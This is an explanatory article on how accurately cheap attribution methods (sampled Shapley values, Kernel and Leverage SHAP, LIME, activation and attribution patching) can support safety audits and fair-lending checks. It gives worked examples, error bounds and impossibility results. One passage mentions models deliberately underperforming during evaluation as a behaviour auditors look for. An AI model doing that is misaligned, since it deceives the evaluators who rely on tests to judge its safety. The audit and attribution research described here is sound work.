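# Whether Cheap Approximate Explanations Can Be Trusted in Safety Audits

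## What auditors ask of explanations and why they approximate

Technical audits commonly use "explanation" in a narrow sense, to mean a set of scores for how much each input feature or internal component of an AI model contributed to a given output. Such a set is called an attribution. Several attribution methods have precise mathematical definitions, but for most large models, calculating the exact attribution takes far more computation than is available for an audit. Auditors therefore estimate it by sampling, taking a shortcut through the model's gradients, or studying a simpler model (a surrogate) in place of the one they are auditing. The difference between the estimate and the exact attribution is the approximation error, and how much of it an auditor can tolerate depends on what the auditor needs to find out.

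### Audits and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, with loose cost estimates. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months querying the system from outside, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months, costs about $1 million or more, and includes partial access to the system's internals. Full access comes only with multiyear engagements at several million dollars a year. The level of access limits which explanation methods an auditor can use. An auditor who can only send queries can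 vary the inputs and watch the outputs, but cannot change the model's internal parts.

Such an auditor may have to check a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument that draws on evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer writes it before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's illustration, the developer must argue that the system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety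 cases in 1965. Critics, some of whom Buhl and colleagues cite, object that adequate safety cases are so hard to write and review that weak ones create false assurance.

Safety cases use explanations as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "mechanistic" evidence, which explains the model's behaviour, as a separate category from test results, benchmark comparisons and expert judgement. Without knowing the error in an attribution, auditors can't judge how much the safety argument can rely on it.

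### Two questions for an explanation

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses a forbidden feature. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists these features: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the applicant's past exercise of consumer-credit rights. Few lenders would feed race into a model directly. The harder problem is a proxy, an input such as a postcode that looks innocent but carries much of the same information.

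Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders check credit models for discrimination. Most firms start by reviewing whether each input is a protected characteristic and whether it has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then check statistically for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Some institutions keep red, yellow and green lists: red features may not enter a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relation to credit. These steps examine only the inputs. An attribution is one way to find out what the trained model does with a yellow feature.

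In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, amended its regulation under the Act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, which occurs when neutral criteria fall harder on a protected group without a legitimate rationale. The law firm Cullen LLP's *CFPB issues final rule amending Regulation B* explains that neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender intentionally designs or applies them as proxies. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact, so the amendment may not settle the question. Under either reading, an auditor needs to know which inputs drive the score.

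The other question is which internal components of a language model produce a dangerous behaviour seen in testing, such as writing working attack code or deliberately underperforming during evaluation. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems for deception and dangerous capabilities, argues in its statement of aims, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), for adding an account of the model's internal structure because it supports better guarantees in situations outside the test set. Apollo Research also lists false confidence among the risks of auditing.

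For both questions, the worst mistake is a false negative, where the approximation ranks an important feature or component as unimportant. The auditor then has no flagged item to check, whereas a false alarm leads only to some extra checking.

### The Shapley value

The best-known definition of an input's contribution comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP framework on this definition, treating the input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The SHAP software library is now widely used.

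The definition needs a way to leave a feature out. A model cannot run with a hole in its input, so the analyst substitutes another value, such as the population average or the value from some other applicant. The substitutes together form the baseline. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's own values and all other features have baseline values. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is as follows, in a form equivalent to the one that Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, use:

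$$\phi_i = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

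Take a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default, from income, debt and postcode.

| Features with the applicant's own values | Model output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| income | 0.30 |
| debt | 0.20 |
| postcode | 0.10 |
| income and debt | 0.60 |
| income and postcode | 0.30 |
| debt and postcode | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.80 |

Three features can enter in six orders. In the order income, debt, postcode, the output climbs from 0.10 to 0.30, then to 0.60, then to 0.80, so the contributions are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20. The same bookkeeping for every order gives:

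| Order of entry | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| income, postcode, debt | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| debt, income, postcode | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| debt, postcode, income | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| postcode, income, debt | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| postcode, debt, income | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.10** |

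The three values add up to 0.70, the difference between the baseline output and the applicant's. Shapley values always add up to this difference. This is one of four properties that, taken together, only the Shapley value satisfies. Another is that a feature that never changes the output receives zero.

Postcode changes the output here only after the applicant's debt has been entered, so it contributes zero in the three orders where it comes before debt. An auditor might save effort by drawing two orders at random, independently of each other. Each draw has a one-half chance of being an order in which postcode contributes nothing, so there is a 25% chance that both are and the auditor reports that the model ignores postcode. There is also a 25% chance that the estimate is 0.20, double the exact value, and a 50% chance that it is the correct 0.10. More draws reduce the risk of error (with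 five orders, the chance of a false zero falls to about 3%), and there are theorems on how fast such errors shrink. Changing postcode alone, with everything else at baseline, is a cruder check and does worse than sampling, because the output always stays at 0.10 and the check misses postcode's effect every time.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many perturbed copies of one input, each with some features switched off, such as words deleted from a text or patches greyed out in an image. The model under audit scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original and keeping only a limited number of features. The coefficients of this linear model, a surrogate in the sense above, are the explanation. With 5,000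 perturbed copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop; explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

The original LIME paper contains a good example of what an auditor hopes for. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An auditor could not have discovered this from the accuracy figure alone. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no faithful linear fit may exist.

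A linear model's coefficients also depend on how the rows are weighted. A model fitted to all eight rows of the credit example with equal weights has coefficients 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, the same as the Shapley values. A model fitted only to the applicant and the three variants with one feature switched off has coefficients 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20. Neither fit involves sampling, so the difference comes from the weighting.

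### Activation patching and attribution patching

Shapley values and LIME, as described so far, need only inputs and outputs, while activation patching requires access to the model's internals. A language model has many small parts, such as neurons and attention heads (which move information from one position in the text to another), and each part produces an activation, a number or list of numbers, at every position. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one key detail, copies the activation of a single part from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Copying activations one at a time from the original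 run into the altered run shows which ones are enough to restore the answer "Mary".

The copying can also go the other way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, start from the prompt that shows the behaviour, $x^{\text{clean}}$, and overwrite component $n$ with its activation on a reference prompt, $x^{\text{noise}}$. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of the behaviour, the effect is

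$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The component's contribution is this effect averaged over many pairs of prompts. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists these names and gives advice on reading the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found many variants in the literature and little consensus on how to set up the technique.

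Attribution patching estimates the same quantity without doing the experiment. A gradient gives the slope of the output measure with respect to each activation, that is, how fast the measure changes as the activation begins to move. Multiplying that slope by the difference between the two activations gives a prediction of what the patch would do:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}$$

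This estimate would be exact if the rest of the model responded linearly to the activation, but it does not. Kramár and colleagues found kinds of components that the estimate regularly misses. Nanda proposed the method to generate hypotheses for slower experiments to test, and for that purpose he considered false negatives much worse than false positives.

### What exact answers cost

An exact Shapley calculation for an arbitrary model needs about $2^n$ model runs, one for each subset of the $n$ features. The example above took eight runs. Twenty features take about a million, and thirty take more than a billion. At a thousandth of a second per run, thirty features would take twelve days for one applicant and one baseline. Analysts often average over many baselines, which increases the computing time in proportion.

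Auditors do not always have to approximate, and some of the exceptions are in credit scoring. Musco and Witter point out that linear models and decision trees have exact methods that need less computation. Grouping the features can also make exact calculation practical. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a lending model whose inputs fall into six blocks, so 64 runs per reference applicant give exact values for the blocks. However, a block's value is generally not the sum of its fields' values, so an auditor who wants to know about one field inside a block still has to calculate its value separately.

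The number of model runs needed is even higher for the internals of language models. Activation patching needs one forward pass (a run of the model) for every component at every position in the text. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at a thousand forward passes per second, patching each node once for a single pair of prompts would take a month. Attribution patching scores all the nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, some 30,000 times less.

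### Three gaps between a cheap explanation and the truth

Approximation error, the gap between the estimate and the exact attribution, is the most obvious problem. The auditor who drew two unlucky orders had this problem. It is also the easiest of the three gaps to study, because the exact attribution is a definite number that researchers can compute in small cases or bound by proof in large ones.

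An exact attribution may still fail to answer the auditor's question. Suppose the lender in the example compares the applicant only with people from the same postcode. The baseline postcode is then the same as the applicant's, so replacing one with the other changes nothing, and postcode's exact Shapley value is zero however the model uses postcodes. The mathematics permits this baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes from a survey of the field that every attribution method relies on assumptions. It identifies the treatment of absent features as an especially consequential choice. The analyst can fill them in from a reference, regardless of the features that are present, or average over values that are plausible given those features. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income, debt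 and postcode are not.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the protected attribute is the square of another input, and a linear model uses only that other input. The protected attribute has a Shapley value of zero because the model never uses it. But the output still varies with the attribute, so the model fails demographic parity, which requires the output to be statistically independent of group membership. Zero is the correct answer for an auditor asking whether the model takes the protected attribute as an input, but it would badly mislead an auditor asking about disparate impact. Correlated inputs cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when a proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, two auditors who train the same kind of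 model on the same data with different random seeds can reach opposite conclusions about reliance on a protected attribute.

Both of these gaps exist even if everyone is honest. The remaining gap is between the explanation a model's owner reports and the one an honest computation would have produced. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the incentive. A bank that refuses a loan would rather give an explanation that nobody can contest than one the applicant could use to prove discrimination in court. Because the model is confidential, the bank can compute the explanation on a different model from the one that made the decision. It can also use the real model but choose the explanation method's settings to suit itself, since many methods involve randomness and have adjustable parameters. In the credit example, a dishonest owner could keep drawing pairs of orders until postcode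 came out at zero. That would take four attempts on average, and none of the numbers in the reported pair would be false. Audits at the two lower levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* can catch mistakes but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception, and at the lowest level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

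## How accurate sampled Shapley values can be proved to be

Of the three gaps, only approximation error can be bounded with a theorem before the audit begins. The simplest such theorem for Shapley values covers the method from the credit example, which draws feature orders at random, records what each feature contributes in each order, and averages each feature's contributions.

### A bound for random orders

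Let $X$ be the contribution of feature $i$ in one randomly drawn order. The expected value of $X$ is exactly the Shapley value $\phi_i$, because the Shapley value is the average over all orders. After $M$ independent draws, the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is the mean of $M$ such contributions. Suppose that no single contribution can be larger than $B$ in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, then gives

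$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{Mt^2}{2B^2}\right)$$

This covers one feature. The chance that at least one of $n$ features misses by $t$ or more is at most the sum of the $n$ separate chances, and this holds even though all the features share the same orders. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature satisfies

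$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound containing this expression for a system that uses Shapley values to choose which sentences a language model reads.

If the model's output is a probability, $B=1$ is always safe. With 20 features and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 6.68, so bounding the error by 0.05 takes about 5,300 orders and bounding it by 0.01 takes about 134,000. Each order requires about 20 model runs because the features enter one at a time.

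| Features | Tolerance | Orders | Model runs | Runs for exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 5,300 | 107,000 | 1.05 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.7 million | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 0.05 | 5,700 | 170,000 | 1.07 billion |
| 30 | 0.01 | 142,000 | 4.3 million | 1.07 billion |

With 20 features, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 this way takes more computation than finding the exact values. With 30 features, sampling takes far less computation, since the number of orders grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the number of orders only from 5,300 to about 8,500, but halving the tolerance quadruples it.

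The bound must hold for every possible model, so it usually overstates how many orders are needed. In the credit example, postcode's contribution is either 0 or 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 380 orders would put its estimate within 0.01 of the truth 95% of the time, whereas the bound for a single feature with $B=1$ requires about 74,000. But an auditor does not know the standard deviation in advance, and estimating it from the same draws can mislead. For example, if postcode contributes nothing in either of two sampled orders, its estimated contribution and estimated standard deviation are both zero.

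In practice, the number of sampled orders can be much smaller than the theorem requires. *Shapley Context Pruning* uses 50 orders for problems with about ten components, though it recommends more. For ten components and 50 orders, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below $0.49B$ with 95% confidence.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, one of the most popular methods in the SHAP library, samples subsets of features instead of orders. It treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression. Each subset $S$ supplies one data point, in which the features present predict how far the output rises above the baseline output. The squared error at that point has the weight

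$$w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula is infinite for the empty set and the full set. Sarpong and Commey explain that Kernel SHAP therefore treats those two as hard constraints, so the coefficients must add up to the total rise. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all subsets returns exactly the Shapley values.

In the credit example, the six remaining subsets all have the same weight. For each subset, the table shows the rise the model produces and the rises that two sets of coefficients predict. One set is the exact Shapley values (0.30 for income, 0.30 for debt, 0.10 for postcode). The other wrongly gives postcode zero and splits the total between income and debt.

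| Subset | Actual rise | Predicted, exact values | Predicted, postcode at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| debt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| postcode | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| income and debt | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| income and postcode | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| debt and postcode | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | **0.12** | **0.15** |

No coefficients that add up to 0.70 give an error below 0.12. Even the best fit is poor because postcode matters only in combination with debt, which a linear formula cannot express.

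With many features, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets and fits the regression to that sample. It draws each subset with probability proportional to $w(S)$, which favours very small and very large subsets. With 20 features, about 30% of draws contain either a single feature or all but one, and fewer than 3% contain exactly ten. Every model run helps to estimate all the coefficients, so the method makes good use of a small number of runs.

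For years, nobody had proved how large the method's error could be after a given number of runs. Existing results covered only the limit of very large samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) checks one such result on an example with four features, where the exact values are easy to compute. Such results describe how the error eventually shrinks, but do not guarantee its size after 500 runs.

### Leverage SHAP

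Musco and Witter obtained a guarantee by changing the sampling rule. The leverage score of a data point measures how much influence it can have on a regression. Sampling in proportion to these scores is a well-studied way to solve a large regression from a few of its points. Computing the scores normally requires going through all $2^n$ subsets of the features, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a subset $S$ is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. Their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then pick a random subset of that size. With 20 features, each size receives about 5% of the draws.

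Write $E(x)$ for the regression's total squared error over all subsets when its coefficients are $x$, and $\tilde\phi$ for the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

$$E(\tilde\phi)\;\le\;(1+\epsilon)\,E(\phi)$$

after an expected $O\!\left(n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$ model runs, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. The number of runs thus grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But the regression's total error is not what an auditor wants to know. In the credit example, the coefficients with postcode at zero have a squared error of 0.15 against the best possible 0.12, which is 25% more. A guarantee with $\epsilon=0.25$ therefore permits a report that postcode has no influence.

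A corollary turns the theorem into a bound on the attributions themselves:

$$\|\phi-\tilde\phi\|_2^2\;\le\;\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|_2^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the squared error of the best linear fit divided by the variation that the fit captures. In the credit example it is 2.25. On the four data sets small enough for Musco and Witter to compute it, the median ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. Computing $\gamma$ exactly requires running the model on every subset, so an auditor who could do it would not need to sample. The corollary also limits only the sum of the squared errors, not how the error is distributed among features. Reporting postcode as zero, and income and debt as 0.35 each, gives a summed squared error of only 8% of $\|\phi\|_2^2$.

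Measured errors are much smaller than the proven bounds. Musco and Witter trained tree models, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, on eight data sets and compared the estimates with the exact values. On the Adult data set, which has 12 features, the mean relative squared error after 120 model runs was about 1.0% for the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP and 0.4% for Leverage SHAP. Taking the square roots gives a typical total error of about 10% and 6% of the length of the attribution vector. That is good accuracy for the features that dominate a prediction, but a feature whose attribution is a tenth of the vector's length could still be estimated as near zero.

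Leverage SHAP had on average 50% of the library's squared error across all the settings in which neither method was exact. Halving the squared error reduces the error itself by about 29%. The ratio of squared errors varied widely, falling as low as 0.05 with eight features but staying between 0.49 and 0.75 on the four largest data sets.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the released Leverage SHAP software, which fixes the number of subsets of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds, but leave the proof to future work. An auditor who cites a theorem should check that it covers the software that produced the numbers.

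### Newer guarantees and estimators

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) gave the first guarantee for Kernel SHAP itself at finite sample sizes in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their framework also covers Leverage SHAP and related estimators, whether or not they can draw the same subset twice. The bounds depend on quantities built from the model's outputs on all subsets, and the researchers acknowledge that the bounds "cannot be instantiated by the user". The bounds help researchers compare sampling rules, but they do not give an auditor an error bar for a particular applicant.

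Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, proved a bound with explicit constants. Their algorithm keeps a running average of the model's outputs and subtracts it from each new one, which reduces the random variation in the estimate. If the outputs never exceed $C$ in size, then

$$\frac{36\,n\,D^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

model runs keep the length of the whole error vector below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For Shapley values, $D^*$ is about 6.2 with 20 features and approaches $\pi^2$ as the number grows. Shifting a probability so that it runs from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$ makes $C=\tfrac12$ and leaves the attributions unchanged. With 20 features, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1.95 million runs. Random orders need about 2.1 million for the same guarantee on the whole vector, and exact calculation needs 1.05 million. Adalina's theorem becomes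 valuable with more features: with 100, it requires about 13 million runs, while the bound for random orders requires 66 million.

A method with a better worst-case bound can still give a worse estimate. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP was sometimes significantly more accurate than Adalina at estimating the Shapley value. They also explained an inconsistency in earlier results about paired sampling, in which the algorithm evaluates each sampled subset together with its complement. Pairing always helps if the output never changes sign, as with a probability, but it can make the estimate worse otherwise.

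EASE, the estimator proposed by Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, starts from the observation that most existing methods have the same main source of error. Each method uses, openly or implicitly, some simple function $h$ that approximates $v$ and whose Shapley values are easy to compute. For a suitable weight $\gamma_i(S)$, which depends on the sampling rule,

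$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(h)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_i(S)\,\{v(S)-h(S)\}\big]$$

Sampling has to estimate only the second term. If $h$ is close to $v$, this term varies little and a few runs are enough. If $h$ is poor, the estimate becomes noisy, but the correction still applies. EASE uses some of its runs for a pilot sample, chooses $h$ and the sampling rule from the results, and then draws fresh subsets for the estimate. In the EASE paper's experiments, it had a lower mean squared error than existing estimators for the same number of runs. It can also target a single feature's value or the total for a group of features, which suits an auditor interested in one forbidden input. The pilot sample is a weak point because it cannot direct later draws towards an interaction that did not appear in it.

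### Limits on any fast method

For some models, exact algorithms already make sampling unnecessary. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size) for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that output a number. This holds with a fixed baseline, or when absent features are drawn independently of those present. For tree ensembles that output a class by voting, and for common kinds of neural network, exact calculation is NP-hard or worse, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A lender using a boosted-tree model can therefore have exact attributions for its score even when exact attributions for the resulting class are intractable.

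*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) found a similar contrast for logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring. Computing exact Shapley values for the model's output probability is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. But the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the inputs, and its Shapley values follow from a short formula.

Musco and Witter show that approximation is also hard if the error must be small relative to the true value. Suppose that $v$ is zero for every subset, or for every subset except one. The Shapley values are all zero in the first case but not in the second, so any method guaranteed to estimate them within a constant factor must distinguish the two cases. If the auditor can only query the model, this may require trying every subset. If the model is supplied as a circuit, it amounts to deciding whether any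 input produces a nonzero output, which is an NP-complete problem.

These Shapley results show NP-hardness, #P-hardness or similar, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would imply that P = NP, which remains an open question. This hardness does not by itself show that exact calculation must take exponential time. None of the results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, under which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The argument about models that can only be queried needs no unproven hypothesis because it counts queries.

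The argument's worst case rarely matters in an audit. If there are 20 features and the exceptional subset contains ten of them, with an output of 1, each of the ten has a Shapley value of about one in two million, and hardly any auditor needs to find an effect that small. Effects of one or two percentage points are a more realistic concern. Estimating these accurately takes many samples, because the number required by the sampling bound grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

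### Small effects of a forbidden feature

A small absolute tolerance can still be too loose. If 20 features share a total of 0.70, their average value is 0.035, so a tolerance of 0.05 is larger than the average attribution. Values also tend to shrink as the number of contributors grows. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies this for data sets that several owners pool to train a model. Under smoothness assumptions, the value of one data set among $I$ typically shrinks in proportion to $\log I/I$, so an estimator's absolute error must shrink faster than that for its relative error to vanish. The theorem does not cover input features, but the same difficulty arises whenever many inputs share a fixed total.

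Suppose postcode's exact value is 0.02. An effect of this size can decide the outcome for applicants close to the lender's cut-off, but an estimate with a tolerance of 0.05 could easily come out at zero. To be sure of separating 0.02 from zero, the auditor needs a tolerance of just under 0.01. Estimating the value to within 10% needs a tolerance of 0.002. For all 20 features, that takes about 3.3 million orders and 67 million model runs, about 60 times as many runs as exact calculation.

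An auditor who knows in advance which feature matters needs far fewer runs. For postcode alone, each order needs only two, one just before postcode enters and one just after. A tolerance of 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 148,000 runs, compared with 2.7 million for all 20 features. This does not help in a search for unknown proxies, because any of the features might be one.

### Errors that more sampling leaves in place

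Every bound so far assumes that the auditor can compute $v(S)$ exactly. Often $v(S)$ is itself an estimate. If the definition averages over a whole population of reference applicants, for instance, the auditor may use only 200 of them. Let $v^*$ be the correct function and suppose that the version in use is never wrong by more than $\eta$. A contribution is the difference between two values of $v$, so it can be wrong by up to $2\eta$, and so can the average of any number of contributions. The full bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* therefore has a second term:

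$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i^*|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}+2\eta$$

With 20 features and $\eta=0.01$, sampling 134,000 orders guarantees an error of at most 0.03. A million orders guarantee at most 0.024, and no number can guarantee less than 0.02. The worst case requires the errors in $v$ before and after a feature is added to have opposite signs, whereas an error that is the same for every subset cancels out.

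Musco and Witter tested the effect of errors in $v$ by adding random noise to the model outputs. The Iris data set has only four features, so the better estimators evaluated every subset, and all their remaining error came from the noise.

Repeating a calculation does not reveal this kind of error. Suppose an auditor runs the estimate ten times with new random orders and gets nearly the same answer each time. This shows that the variance from the choice of orders is low, but the bias may still be high. If all ten runs use the same 200 reference applicants, they share whatever error those applicants introduce, and averaging the runs does not remove it. The crude check that changes only the postcode is an extreme case, with no variance and a constant error.

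When the error comes from a small reference sample, the auditor can remove it with little extra computation by drawing a new reference applicant from the full population for every order. The choice of applicant then becomes part of the random variation, which shrinks as $M$ grows, and the original bound applies without the second term. No similar fix exists if $v$ comes from an imitation of the model or if the reference population is itself unrepresentative.

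### What an auditor can state

Suppose an auditor runs 5,300 orders on one applicant and estimates postcode's value at 0.00. The proof then gives 95% confidence that the exact value for this applicant and baseline is between −0.05 and 0.05, so it could still be 0.04. The proof also requires a known $B$, and a model that outputs log-odds instead of a probability may have no obvious one.

Most audits cover many applicants. If the auditor repeats the calculation for 1,000 people at 95% confidence each, up to 50 of them can be expected to have at least one value outside the tolerance. Making the guarantee hold for all 1,000 at once requires about 10,900 orders per person, roughly twice as many as before. This means about 217 million model runs, which would take two and a half days at a thousandth of a second each.

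The confidence level also assumes that nobody picks among several runs. If each run has a 5% chance of falling outside the tolerance, a lender who makes 14 runs has a better than even chance of getting at least one such result. The proof also does not establish that the baseline suits the auditor's question.

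## What an exact attribution would still leave unknown

With unlimited computing power, auditors could replace every estimate with the exact Shapley value and eliminate the approximation error. They would still have to infer from the scores how the model behaves, such as whether more debt would raise an applicant's predicted risk. For many kinds of model, nothing guarantees that this inference is correct.

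### One score, opposite behaviour

For example, a model might predict the probability of default from a single input, the applicant's debt as a percentage of income. The applicant's figure is 40% and the baseline is 20%. With one feature, the Shapley value is the output at 40% minus the output at 20%. The table shows four possible models, whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

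| Model | Output at 20% (baseline) | Output at 35% | Output at 40% (applicant) | Output at 45% | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Debt has the same score in models A, B and C, although near the applicant's debt level, A's output stays flat as debt increases, B's rises and C's falls. Model D behaves exactly like B when debt is between 35% and 45%, but debt's score in D is zero. An auditor who concludes from this zero that D ignores debt gets a false negative, even though the score is exact.

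*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same thing can happen in much larger models. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the applicant and the average output over the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

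The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, one that includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. Part of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model that has both. The proof uses a model that depends on only one feature. Linearity and completeness make that feature's score equal to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from the applicant can move that average, and therefore the score, to any level without changing the behaviour nearby.

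### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish models that rise with debt from models that fall, using a rule that looks only at the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "falling" for any falling model. Specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rising" for any rising model. Models B and C have identical scores, so the rule must answer "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$, which gives

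$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\;\le\;1$$

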